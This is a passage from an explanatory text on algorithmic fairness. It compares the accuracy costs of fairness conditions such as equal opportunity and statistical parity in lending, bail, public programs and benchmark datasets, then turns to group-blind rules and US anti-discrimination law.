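
Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity gives a lender a reason to improve its predictions, because the lender then bears part of the cost when they are poor. A lender that only maximizes profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to recognize good borrowers in a small group.

Better data are also valuable to a lender that faces no fairness condition. The argument therefore needs the condition to make the data worth more, which happens only if the data reduce the cost of the condition:

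value of data under the condition = value without it + fall in the condition's cost.

Suppose the hypothetical lender can buy one of two data sets on group B. The smaller one shows which 40 of the 100 people who score 0.4 will repay and which 60 will default. The larger one identifies everyone in B who will repay.

| Data on B | Correct decisions, no condition | Correct decisions, equal opportunity |
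|---|---|---|
| Current scores | 2,470 | 2,450 |
| Smaller data set | 2,510 | 2,510 |
| Larger data set | 2,600 | 2,550 |

The smaller data set adds 40 correct decisions without the equal opportunity condition and 60 with it, so the incentive argument holds in this case. The data set raises B's true positive rate to 80%, the same as A's, so equal opportunity no longer reduces the number of correct decisions.

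The larger data set lets the lender make 130 more correct decisions without the condition, but only 100 more with it. The lender could now accept all 250 repayers in B, but A's true positive rate is still 80%, and equalizing the rates with the fewest errors means turning away 50 people in B who are certain to repay. The lender therefore accepts 20% of B instead of 25%.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this result. If a profit-maximizing lender accepts a smaller share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group, but a larger share of the people in it who would repay, equal opportunity makes the lender lend less to the disadvantaged group, which statistical parity never does. A lender can also comply by cutting loans to the better-off group, as in the earlier example where a default cost three times as much as rejecting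 someone who would have repaid.

*Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) proves that more informative predictions reduce the cost of a parity condition. Because the proof measures that cost from a fixed benchmark, it shows only that a lender under the condition does better with more information, which is true of both data sets here. It doesn't establish the incentive argument's claim that the condition gives the lender an extra reason to buy them.

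The incentive is also weak for small groups, which the argument is meant to help. If B had 100 applicants with the same mix of scores, the smaller data set would be worth only 6 correct decisions under equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues note that equalized odds gives a much stronger incentive, because a small group that is hard to predict limits how well the lender can classify everyone.

Another option is to collect the data without imposing a condition. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) recommends this as an alternative to lower cutoffs because it can raise the lender's return and give the lender a reason to accept more of the group. With the smaller data set, the invented lender would accept 240 people in B instead of 200 even if no rule required it.

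### Limits of the profit figures

A percentage loss in profit is not comparable with a percentage loss in accuracy. Suppose the invented lender earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses one on each default, for a maximum profit of 720 units. Under statistical parity, it earns 140 units less and makes 140 fewer correct decisions. Its profit falls by 19.4% but its accuracy by only 4.67 percentage points, because losses on defaults offset many of the gains on repaid loans, so the lost profit is divided by a smaller total. The 30.2% loss in the credit-score study therefore can't be compared with the accuracy losses in other studies.

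These costs also depend on how default is defined. Hardt and colleagues estimate that an 18% chance of default on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance on a new loan. They counted default on any account because it shows more clearly how equal opportunity differs from equalized odds. If only 2% of all applicants defaulted, nearly everyone in each group would repay. Equal opportunity would then require almost the same decisions as statistical parity and cost the lender about as much.

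The sample also differs from a lender's applicants because it represents people with credit records, whether or not they wanted a loan. Black people, young people and residents of poorer areas were less likely to have a score. The racial categories are partly estimates. Before 1981 the Social Security form offered only "white", "black" and "other", so the Federal Reserve used a statistical model to predict which people who had filled in the older form would have chosen Asian or Hispanic.

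The records are more than 20 years old, and the Federal Reserve warned that results from 2003 and 2004 might not hold in other periods. Researchers still use them partly because there is little to replace them. The main public data on American mortgage applications included neither credit scores nor defaults as of 2022, according to *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024). The version that fairness researchers share has only summary figures for each score and group, as Responsibly's *Demo* explains, so nobody can use it to train a better model and see how much the costs would fall.

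### Whether a lower cutoff helps the borrower

The profit comparison treats a loan as a benefit even to someone who defaults on it. Liu and colleagues examined what happens to borrowers afterward. In their model, a bank sets a cutoff for each group, and each loan then changes the borrower's credit score. In the simulations, repaying adds 75 points, defaulting subtracts 150, and a rejected applicant's score stays the same. A borrower who repays with probability *p* can therefore expect a change of

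75*p* − 150(1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is above two-thirds.

A loan usually needs a higher probability of repayment to benefit the bank than to benefit the borrower, because the bank loses the amount lent in a default and earns only interest on a repaid loan. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at 80%. Under this assumption, a profit-maximizing bank never lowers a group's average score, but it turns down people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, who would benefit from a loan.

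Lowering the cutoff therefore helps the group at first. Once the bank reaches people with less than a 67% chance of repaying, each further loan reduces the group's gain, and eventually the group's average score is lower than if nobody had borrowed. Liu and colleagues call this active harm. They call it relative harm when a group does worse than it would have under the profit-maximizing rule.

Their conditions for harm depend on the size of the group as well as its scores. Statistical parity causes active harm if two things are true:

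- Accepting the disadvantaged group at the other group's profit-maximizing rate would lower its average score.
- The disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population.

Group size matters because the bank chooses the common acceptance rate mainly to suit the larger group. Equal opportunity can cause active harm in a similar way, and neither condition is always safer. Equal opportunity is safer in one fairly natural case, where the two groups' scores have the same spread but different averages and lending to everyone above the disadvantaged group's average would raise that group's scores.

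In the invented example, borrowers in B gain 30 points on average if they score 0.8, and lose 60 if they score 0.4 and 105 if they score 0.2. With one threshold for everyone, B's average score rises by 6 points. Under equal opportunity, it stays the same because the losses cancel the gains. Under statistical parity, it falls by 21 points, even though 80 more people get a loan and repay it.

Liu and colleagues ran their simulation on the 2003 data for black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, close to the ratio of 4.6 in the earlier study, statistical parity lowered the average score of black borrowers. Equal opportunity changed it by about as much as the profit-maximizing rule did. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the rules lowered average scores.

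These results depend on the score changes of 75 and 150 points, which Liu and colleagues assumed rather than estimated from data. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points, statistical parity would lower B's average score by 1.5 points instead of 21. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that being refused a loan does no harm. Liu and colleagues point out that mismeasurement strengthens the case for fairness conditions, because a bank that underestimates a group's scores lends to it too little and can lower that group's cutoff further before the loans harm the group.

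They also suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank chooses the cutoff that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most while keeping lost profit within a set limit. Unlike a fairness condition, this would never lead the bank to lend to people who are likely to end up worse off, provided the bank can predict how loans affect them.

### Later tests of the delayed effects

Predicting the later effects of a lending decision is difficult. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method for lenders that don't know the formula linking a decision to those effects. The method learns from records of what happened to earlier borrowers. Its guarantees hold only if conditions stay the same between collecting those records and using the classifier, which is a strong assumption when the effects take years to appear.

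Equal access to loans may do little to equalize credit scores over several rounds of lending. In the simulations in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a fairness constraint narrowed the gap in approval rates, but the disadvantaged group's scores barely improved with or without it. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates long-run lending with the 2003 data, tracks the gaps in both average scores and approvals.

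Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether lower cutoffs could also benefit the lender later on. An applicant at the break-even point who gets a loan and repays it comes back with a higher score and is now a profitable customer. If they default, they come back with a lower score, and the lender turns them away and loses nothing more. The lender's later profit therefore rises whenever repayment improves scores, however much a default lowers them, because the borrower bears the harm of a lower score.

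The simulations on the 2003 data assumed that a default lowered a score by 150 points and a rejection lowered it by 50. The first rule tested reduces the rejection rate of the worst-off group without raising anyone's cutoff. The most profitable cutoff for black applicants was about 655. If repayment added 37.5 points to a score, the lender could lower that cutoff to about 620 and leave both itself and black applicants at least as well off in the next round. If repayment added 75 points, the lender could lower it to about 580, and at 150 points to about 550. This comparison leaves out what the lender loses on the extra loans in the first round.

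The lender no longer benefited when it set its cutoffs to equalize acceptance rates, as statistical parity requires. It then also raised the cutoff for white applicants, from about 600 to as high as 700. White applicants made up 88% of the population, and the profit lost on them outweighed the gain from lending to more black applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's accuracy can improve because borrowers are worse off. They simulated an extreme case in which scores never rise and a default lowers them by 150 points. As the lender accepted more black applicants who were likely to default, their scores fell and fewer of them qualified for a second loan. The lender could then correctly reject them, so its accuracy rose. Its profit never exceeded what it would have earned with the original cutoff.

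## Costs measured in bail, public programs and census data

The lender in the credit-score study could make any number of loans and measured its losses in profit. Courts and public programs often have a fixed number of places. A court's losses are violent crimes that detention would have prevented, and a program's losses are people in need whom it didn't reach. A study of bail found that statistical parity would lead released defendants to commit 9% more violent crime, but a study of four public programs found that equal opportunity caused almost no loss.

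### Pretrial detention in Broward County

The bail study, by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, used the Florida records that ProPublica had collected for its investigation of COMPAS. It covered black and white defendants who received a COMPAS score within 30 days of an arrest for more than an ordinary traffic offense. It included only those who were arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years out of custody without such an arrest. This left 3,377 people.

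The researchers trained their own model on everything in the records except race, rather than using the COMPAS scores. Their model predicted violent crime slightly better than COMPAS did, with an AUC of 75% compared with 73%, and adding race did not improve it.

Every rule in the comparison detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS classifies as medium or high risk. For each fairness condition, the researchers found the thresholds that minimized violent crime. They chose the thresholds using 70% of the defendants, measured the results on the rest, and averaged them over 100 random splits.

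| Condition | Detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

A low-risk detainee is someone whom the baseline, a single threshold for everyone, would have released. The number of detainees stays the same, so under statistical parity a court that detains 100 people would hold 17 low-risk defendants and release 17 riskier ones in their place. Each split tested the rules on only about 1,000 defendants, of whom about 300 were detained, so 17% is roughly 50 people.

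For conditional statistical parity, the researchers treated prior convictions, grouped into four bands, as the only legitimate factor. This condition cost the least because prior convictions explain part of the difference in risk between the groups.

The single threshold also does harm, mainly to black defendants. It detained 40% of them and 18% of white defendants. Among people not arrested for a violent crime in the following two years, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues do not claim to know which policy is best. They suggest ways to reduce the harm while keeping one threshold, such as collecting better data, detaining fewer people overall, or supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

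Cruz and Hardt later left the COMPAS records out of their study because several reviews had found severe problems with the data collection. These included biased measurements and label leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into the features a model uses to predict it.

The bail study's sample probably also exaggerates violent reoffending. Someone arrested for a violent crime after three months enters the sample immediately, but someone with no such arrest enters only after two years out of custody. The sample therefore leaves out some people who were not arrested. This is a reason not to treat 9% and 7% as precise estimates, though it doesn't overturn the finding that equalizing the rates has a cost.

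### Public programs with a fixed number of places

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied programs that can offer help to only some of the people who need it.

| Program | What the model predicts | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
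| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Serious violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Higher- and lower-income neighborhoods |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | Student does not return next year | 25% | 10,000 | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
| Help for school crowdfunding projects, United States | Project misses its funding goal | 24% | 1,000 | Higher- and lower-poverty schools |

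The first three came from work with the agencies concerned. The fourth is a hypothetical program based on public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask for classroom donations. Rodolfa and colleagues included it so that others could repeat the analysis.

They measured performance by precision, the share of those on the list who turned out to have the predicted problem. A random list would have a precision equal to the base rate. The models' precision was roughly double the base rate in three of the programs, and over 48% in the mental health program, where the base rate was 12%.

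Equal opportunity here means that the program reaches the same share of people in need in each group. Without this condition, the mental health list reached white people in need at a 50% higher rate than other people in need. In El Salvador, the disparity between students who were old for their grade and other students was as high as 250%.

To remove these gaps, the researchers started with an earlier set of people whose outcomes were known. They worked down each group's ranking until the list was full, selecting an equal share of the people who needed help in each group. This gave them the number of places for each group. They filled those places with each group's highest scorers from a later period and checked who turned out to need help. They repeated this over 5 to 10 periods for each program.

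Equalizing the true positive rates greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every program. One point is 5 people on a list of 500, or 100 students on a list of 10,000. In one test of the mental health program, the researchers adjusted every model they had trained, and precision fell by an average of 0.06 points, which is less than one person on a list of 500.

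None of the differences in precision was statistically significant. That alone would be weak evidence, because 5 to 10 periods are too few to detect a small loss reliably. The size of the estimates and the similar results in four quite different programs are more convincing.

More complicated methods did no better. Rodolfa and colleagues tried choosing the best model separately for each group, but this equalized the rates less well for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of the population in the mental health data. A model may score best on a small group only by chance. The method became competitive when the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20%.

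They also tested a model trained to equalize false negative rates. Selecting its 500 highest scorers left as large a gap as doing the same with an ordinary model. The training had equalized the rates at the model's own threshold, and a list of 500 required a different one.

### Why swapping places can cost so little

The hypothetical lender loses accuracy when it accepts someone with a score below 0.5. But a program with a fixed number of places, once full, can add someone only by removing someone else, so it loses the difference between their scores.

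Suppose a program has 500 places and a cutoff of 0.60. To equalize the true positive rates, it has to give 50 of group A's places to group B, which moves the thresholds to 0.64 in A and 0.56 in B. If scores are spread evenly over this range, the people who lose a place score 0.62 on average, and those who gain one score 0.58. The program then reaches 50 × 0.04 = 2 fewer people in need, and precision falls by 0.4 points. In general,

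precision lost = share of places swapped × average difference in score.

The first swap lowers precision by almost nothing, because the two people involved both score about 0.60. Each later swap lowers it more as the thresholds move apart. If few people scored near the cutoff, the same 50 swaps might move the thresholds to 0.75 and 0.45. The scores of the two people in each swap would then differ by 0.15 on average, and precision would fall by 1.5 points.

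Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results. A program with few places has a high cutoff, and many of the people just above and just below it have the predicted problem, so small changes in the thresholds can close the gap. They expect a larger loss of accuracy in programs with more places, or where the model predicts much less well for one group. When they varied the length of the mental health list, they saw no sign of a larger loss with longer lists, but they did not test a program with places for most of the people in need.

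### Income, credit and COMPAS benchmarks

Most studies of fairness methods don't fix the number of places and simply report accuracy. Celis and colleagues tested their algorithm this way on 45,222 income records from the Adult dataset, comparing men with women. They required similar statistical rates, similar false discovery rates, or both, and averaged the results over five random splits. The table gives the ratio of the lower group's rate to the higher group's.

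| Rates constrained | Accuracy | Ratio of statistical rates | Ratio of true positive rates | Ratio of false discovery rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Statistical | 77% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| False discovery | 83% | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Both | 44% | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

Constraining the statistical rates lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points, which removed most of the model's advantage over simply predicting that everyone earns $50,000 or less. That prediction would be right about 75% of the time, since about three-quarters of the people in Adult earn that amount.

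Constraining the false discovery rates did not reduce accuracy because their ratio was already 0.84. Celis and colleagues did not constrain the true positive rates, whose ratio was 0.86. A four-fifths rule for true positive rates would therefore not have reduced accuracy on these data, whereas one for statistical rates reduced it substantially.

Imposing both constraints reduced accuracy to 44%, far below the trivial rule's, and the result varied widely between splits. Celis and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of combining accuracy with several fairness conditions. They also used a very simple probability model and expect a better one to reduce the losses.

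On the German credit data, constraining the statistical rates caused no clear loss of accuracy compared with other methods. On COMPAS, it reduced accuracy, and the algorithm had trouble reaching the required ratios. Celis and colleagues attribute this trouble to their probability model's poor fit to the data.

The German result deserves little weight. Celis and colleagues used the data set to compare men with women, but Cruz and Hardt point out that it has only 1,000 people, dates from 1973 to 1975, and has coding problems that make it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately.

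Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, used Adult, COMPAS and the German data to test a method that needs no group thresholds. For each person, the method averages the model's predictions under the two values of the protected attribute. Accuracy stayed within 0.5 points of the original model's for all three types of model tested on each data set.

However, the method reduced the gap in statistical rates by at most 38%. Averaging does not correct for other features that act as proxies for the group. Accuracy fell only a little, partly because the method corrects so little of the gap, and this loss is not comparable with the loss from closing the gap completely.

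### Unprocessing

The tests on Adult also show why fairness methods are hard to compare. Another method limited the gap in false positive rates and was 85% accurate, 2 percentage points more than Celis and colleagues' unconstrained classifier. A constraint cannot make the best possible rule more accurate, so that method must have started from a better model.

Cruz and Hardt devised a procedure called unprocessing to separate the quality of the model from the effect of the fairness method. It takes a model trained under a fairness condition, drops the condition, and finds the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy from the model's scores.

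For example, the invented lender's rule for equalized odds is 80% accurate, and the lender's scores allow at most 82.3% accuracy without a fairness condition. Suppose another method achieves equalized odds with 81% accuracy, and unprocessing raises its accuracy to 84%. That method started with better scores, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it is a better way to achieve equalized odds. If the lender took those scores and chose the best thresholds for equalized odds, the result would be at least 81% accurate on the same data, because the other method's rule is one of the rules that those scores allow.

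Cruz and Hardt used this idea to compare 11,000 models. Five of their six data sets come from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, and each cover 600,000 to 2.3 million people. The tasks were to predict income, employment, commuting time, public health insurance and whether someone had recently moved. The sixth is a survey of medical care. The main tests compared four racial groups, and further tests compared only the two largest.

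For each test, the researchers trained 1,000 models using various combinations of four standard model types and five fairness methods. Two of the fairness methods change the data before training, and three change the training itself. The researchers unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate, and adjusted its thresholds to meet equalized odds with tolerances from zero upward. They then compared the results with all the original models on new data.

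In every test, that one model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the other models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. This is strong evidence for the simple procedure of training the most accurate model possible and then adjusting its thresholds.

Other methods sometimes produced a more accurate model than ordinary training. For commuting time and employment, the most accurate model came from a method that removes correlations with race from the data, and for recent moves it came from training under a fairness constraint. These methods may have scored better because some of them use far more computing power; one took about ten times as long as ordinary training. Even in these cases, adjusting the thresholds afterward gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness.

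Even the method that loses the least accuracy in the study can lose a lot. On the income data, the most accurate model had an equalized-odds gap of 38 percentage points among the four racial groups, but only 16 points between the two largest. Adding groups can widen the gap that the thresholds have to close and, under exact equalized odds, lower the performance that every group has to match.

All six data sets are tables of facts about people. Cruz and Hardt think that standard models produce scores close to the true probabilities on such data, and theory predicts that adjusting thresholds works well when scores are this close. They did not test images or text. Sakata and Fukuchi's results give some reason for caution. On celebrity photographs, thresholds on an ordinary model did clearly worse than their method, although that test concerned statistical parity.

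### Adjusting a vendor's scores at a college

An organization may buy its model from a vendor and have access only to the scores. *Fairness Theatre* examines this situation for early warning systems, which colleges use to decide which students need help to finish their programs. The researchers used records from a public college in Ontario to build a model of the same type as the college's purchased system. They then tested six ways of adjusting the model's output, without changing the model itself, on 42,138 students.

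In this study, a positive decision is a prediction that the student will succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom no adviser contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time.

The table compares domestic and international students under four of the methods. The accuracy figures are calculated from the published rates and group sizes and rounded to the nearest point.

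| Method | Gap in statistical rates | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibrated scores | 16 points | 6 points | 84% |
| GetFair | 12 points | 3 points | 84% |
| Reject option | 21 points | 10 points | 84% |
| Bias mitigation | 20 points | 7 points | 83% |
| Group-balanced thresholds | 3 points | 13 points | 64% |

The other two methods barely changed these figures. GetFair narrowed both gaps by lowering the threshold for everyone, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it also increased the share of struggling domestic students the system missed from 44% to 50%.

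The reject option changes uncertain predictions in favor of a disadvantaged group, and bias mitigation looks for and corrects predictions that depend on group membership. Both widened the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. The researchers' versions treated the smaller group as disadvantaged, but the smaller group was international students, who already had the higher rate.

The group-balanced thresholds came closest to statistical parity and lost about 20 points of accuracy. Most of this loss was avoidable, because the researchers set the target at 50% positive predictions in each group, although the original model predicted success for 82% of students overall. Moving both groups to 82% would have changed fewer than 8% of decisions, so it could not have lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. A target of 50% would also flag about half of all students, but the college's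 advisers can handle only 8% to 25%.

Modification with bias scores, which reverses selected predictions, made little difference by residency but had a large effect by gender, where it reduced the gap in true positive rates from 3.5 points to 0.3. It did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. The system missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%, and accuracy fell by about 5 points. The researchers call this kind of result "fairness theatre" because the fairness figures improve while the errors that affect students get worse.

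These losses come from particular versions and settings of the methods, and from a copy of the vendor's system. None of the six methods searched for the two thresholds that equalize true positive rates with the smallest loss. The study is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong when an organization adopts a fairness method than of the smallest loss that a fairness condition requires.

### Why the measured costs differ

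Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers express a loss. Suppose that under the single threshold in Broward County, 10% of all defendants are released and commit a violent crime. The 9% increase under statistical parity is then another 0.9% of all defendants. Since the number of detainees stays the same, the court also detains that many more harmless people. The same result looks quite different on three measures:

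| Measure | Change under statistical parity |
|---|---|
| Violent crimes by released defendants | 9% increase |
| Precision among detainees | 3-point fall |
| Accuracy among all defendants | 1.8-point fall |

The loss in the public programs would be even smaller if measured as accuracy. El Salvador's program chose 10,000 students from yearly groups of about 300,000. If precision fell by one percentage point, the program would reach 100 fewer future dropouts and 100 more students who would have stayed in school anyway. These 200 additional errors would lower accuracy by less than 0.07 percentage points.

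The loss was probably larger in the bail study, even on the same measure. A 3-point fall in precision after swapping 17% of detainees implies that the people the court released and the people it detained instead differed in risk by an average of about 18 percentage points. In the example program with 500 places, the difference was 4 points. The Broward County estimate assumes a share of 10%, but if the true share were 5%, the difference would still be about 9 points.

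The cost also depends on the fairness condition. In Broward County, statistical parity had to offset the difference in risk between black and white defendants. For the public programs, Rodolfa and colleagues required equal opportunity, which gives more places to a group with more people in need. Statistical parity would probably have forced some programs to turn away people in need from one group to admit people with lower scores from another. The results on Adult show how much the choice of condition can change the cost.

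An organization with calibrated scores can estimate how much accuracy it would lose by adopting a fairness condition. It finds the thresholds that meet the condition, then looks up the scores of the people who would receive a different decision. Average results from other courts, schools or lenders are a poor substitute, because they depend on how many people there scored near the cutoff.

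## Rules that may not use group membership, and what the law allows

Group-specific thresholds work only if the decision-maker knows each applicant's group and may act on it. American law forbids employers to set different test-score cutoffs for different groups, and forbids lenders to set different thresholds by race or sex. Researchers have therefore developed methods that use group membership to train a model but not to make decisions. The resulting group-blind classifier can narrow the gap between groups, but it is never more accurate than group-specific thresholds that produce the same statistical rates. It can also reject well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group.

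### Using group labels only in training

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes. Some add the fairness condition to training as a constraint or penalty, and others alter the data before training. Either way, the finished model uses only features other than group membership, so two applicants who match on those features get the same decision whatever their groups.

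Suppose the invented lender wants statistical parity but its rule may use only the score. Nobody in A scores 0.4 or 0.02, so an applicant with either score must belong to B. The most accurate group-blind rule accepts everyone who scores 0.8 or 0.4, rejects everyone who scores 0.2, and accepts a random 200 of the 500 people who score 0.02. This rule accepts 50% of each group, as the group thresholds do.

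| Rule for statistical parity | Repayers accepted in B | Correct decisions | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | 240 | 2,330 | 4.67 points |
| Group-blind rule | 204 | 2,258 | 7.07 points |

The group-blind rule rejects 200 people in B who have a 20% chance of repaying and approves 200 who have a 2% chance. Lending to everyone who scores 0.2 would widen the gap, because half of A has that score but only a fifth of B does.

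Lipton and colleagues prove that if a group-blind rule and the best group thresholds produce the same statistical rate in each group, the group-blind rule is no more accurate than the thresholds, and it is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions. This is because the thresholds accept the people in each group who are most likely to have a positive outcome. The theorem covers limits on either the difference or the ratio between statistical rates. It assumes that the true probabilities are known and vary continuously.

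The theorem does not cover equal opportunity, but a similar conclusion holds because group thresholds are optimal for that condition, so no group-blind rule that satisfies it can do better. The extra loss from a group-blind rule can be zero, as it is for the invented lender, who can satisfy equal opportunity with a single threshold of 0.3 because this adds only the 100 people in B who score 0.4.

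The accuracy a group-blind rule loses depends partly on how well the other features reveal group membership. If they reveal it completely, a flexible enough model can infer each applicant's group and reproduce the group thresholds exactly. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model is as legally suspect as one that uses group membership openly. If the features reveal the group only partly, the model tends to favor people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

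### Hair length, admissions and public data

Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with simulated hiring records for 2,000 people. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and someone with about ten years had an even chance of being hired. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring.

The researchers trained a group-blind model on these records, using a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the correlation between decisions and sex. The model nearly equalized the hiring rates of men and women, but it did so by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old practice because their hair was short, while several long-haired men got jobs despite having too little experience. Group thresholds would have selected the most experienced people of each sex.

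Employers are unlikely to score applicants on hair length, so the researchers also used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science. The program had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by changing the recorded decision to a rejection for 25% of the admitted women. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 59%.

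On the half of the data kept for testing, the group-blind method moved 43 people from admission to rejection. The five women among them had other features that made them look more like male applicants. The method raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to 77.6% and could not raise it further. Group thresholds did hardly better at the same accuracy, reaching 78.3%. Their larger advantage was that they could raise the ratio to about 100% while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point.

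Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The ratios in the table compare the two groups' statistical rates. The last column shows the ratio that group-specific thresholds achieved at the same accuracy as the group-blind method.

| Prediction | Groups | Unconstrained ratio (accuracy) | Group-blind ratio (accuracy) | Group-threshold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 31% (85%) | 29% (85%) | 52.9% |
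| Response to marketing | Marital status | 82% (89%) | 102% (89%) | 100.3% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% (82%) | 85% (74%) | 100.0% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% (87%) | 69% (86%) | 100.4% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% (80%) | 84% (79%) | 100.2% |

On the income data, the method left the ratio slightly lower than it had been without any constraint, and on the credit card data it lowered accuracy by 8 points. These results are not strong evidence against group-blind rules in general, because they come from one method that relies on an approximation and cannot guarantee a particular ratio. On the marketing data, the same method reached parity with no visible loss of accuracy. The theorem shows that no group-blind method can beat group-specific thresholds, but these tests do not show how close the best one could come.

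### The case for a group-blind rule

One argument for group-blind rules is that they treat individuals alike and never accept or refuse anyone because of their group. Under the lender's thresholds for statistical parity, an applicant who scores 0.2 gets a loan in B but is refused in A. The refused applicant can object that someone with the same chance of repaying got a loan only because of their group.

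Under a group-blind method, a short-haired woman with 12 years of experience could still object that the employer hired a less experienced woman with longer hair. Group-specific thresholds preserve the order of merit within each group. A decision-maker can also set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a positive decision, which the group-blind method in the admissions test did not ensure.

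A second, practical argument for group-blind rules is that they need group labels only for the people in the training data. New applicants therefore do not have to disclose their race or religion, and have no reason to misreport it, as they might if the answer determined their threshold.

The most common argument for rules that don't use group membership is legal, since such rules seem to avoid discriminating by group. But Lipton and colleagues point out that the ban on disparate treatment also covers the deliberate use of proxies, such as the literacy tests that American states once used to keep black citizens from voting. They add that group-blind training gives designers a reason to look for proxies, because a feature that predicts only group membership can still improve the results.

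### When banning group membership backfires

A regulator often controls only which inputs a model may use, while a lender or court builds the model to be as accurate as possible. Liang, Lu and Mu (2022), in *Algorithm Design*, ask when such a regulator should ban group membership as an input. They measure fairness by the difference between the two groups' error rates, whereas statistical parity compares acceptance rates. Their analysis covers any regulator who prefers a change that lowers both groups' errors and narrows the difference, whether that regulator cares mostly about total errors or mostly about the difference.

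Liang and colleagues call the inputs other than group membership group-balanced if the best rule for each group makes fewer errors in that group than in the other. They prove that banning the use of group membership makes every such regulator worse off if and only if those inputs are group-balanced.

One example is a lender that knows how often borrowers change address. Frequent moves might indicate that a high-income borrower is reliable but that a low-income borrower is not. In an extreme version, half of each group moves often. High-income borrowers repay if they move often and default if they don't, while low-income borrowers do the opposite. If the lender doesn't know a borrower's income group, accepting frequent movers is right for every high-income borrower and wrong for every low-income one. It can equalize the error rates only by being wrong half the time in both groups. If it also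 knows the income group, it makes no errors.

Inputs are group-skewed if one group has more errors even under the rule best for it. This could happen if hospitals kept less accurate records for low-income patients. A ban then does no harm in the view of at least one kind of regulator. Liang and colleagues expect group balance to be easy to check in data but hard to guess in advance.

A ban on using group membership can also change which other inputs are worth keeping. If a college may use group membership, removing test scores that would affect some decisions makes every regulator worse off, however biased the scores are. If the college may not use group membership, as under California's ban on preferences in public education, some regulators may do better by removing the scores entirely.

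### Employment law in the United States

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in 1971, in a case about an employer that required a high school diploma and used standardized tests.

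Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main employment statute, prohibits both intentional discrimination and disparate impact (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 1995). If a hiring practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose by refusing to adopt a suitable alternative. Business necessity is not a defense to intentional discrimination.

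In 1991, Congress banned the practice of ranking test-takers within their own ethnic groups. An employer may not "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, nor may it adjust the scores or otherwise alter the results on that basis. The ban makes no exception for thresholds that help a disadvantaged group, so an employer cannot use group-specific thresholds to achieve statistical parity or equal opportunity on a test.

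The section does not define an employment-related test, and an employer might argue that a score computed from résumés isn't one. That argument would probably not help, because another provision from 1991 makes it unlawful for race or sex to be even one motivating factor in an employment practice. Title VII does not require statistical parity, and employers need not give any group preferential treatment to correct an imbalance in their workforce.

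An employer whose test has a disparate impact can still change the test for everyone, for example by using different questions. Lipton and colleagues compare group-blind training to designing a test this way before anyone takes it, which they consider consistent with *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam because of the racial pattern among those who passed. However, a group-blind model that reconstructs race from proxies could amount to disparate treatment, so the comparison does not settle whether group-blind training is lawful.

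An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, which still lets a "complaining party" prove disparate impact. The order therefore makes a federal investigation less likely without making group-specific thresholds lawful.

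### Credit law and the 2026 rule

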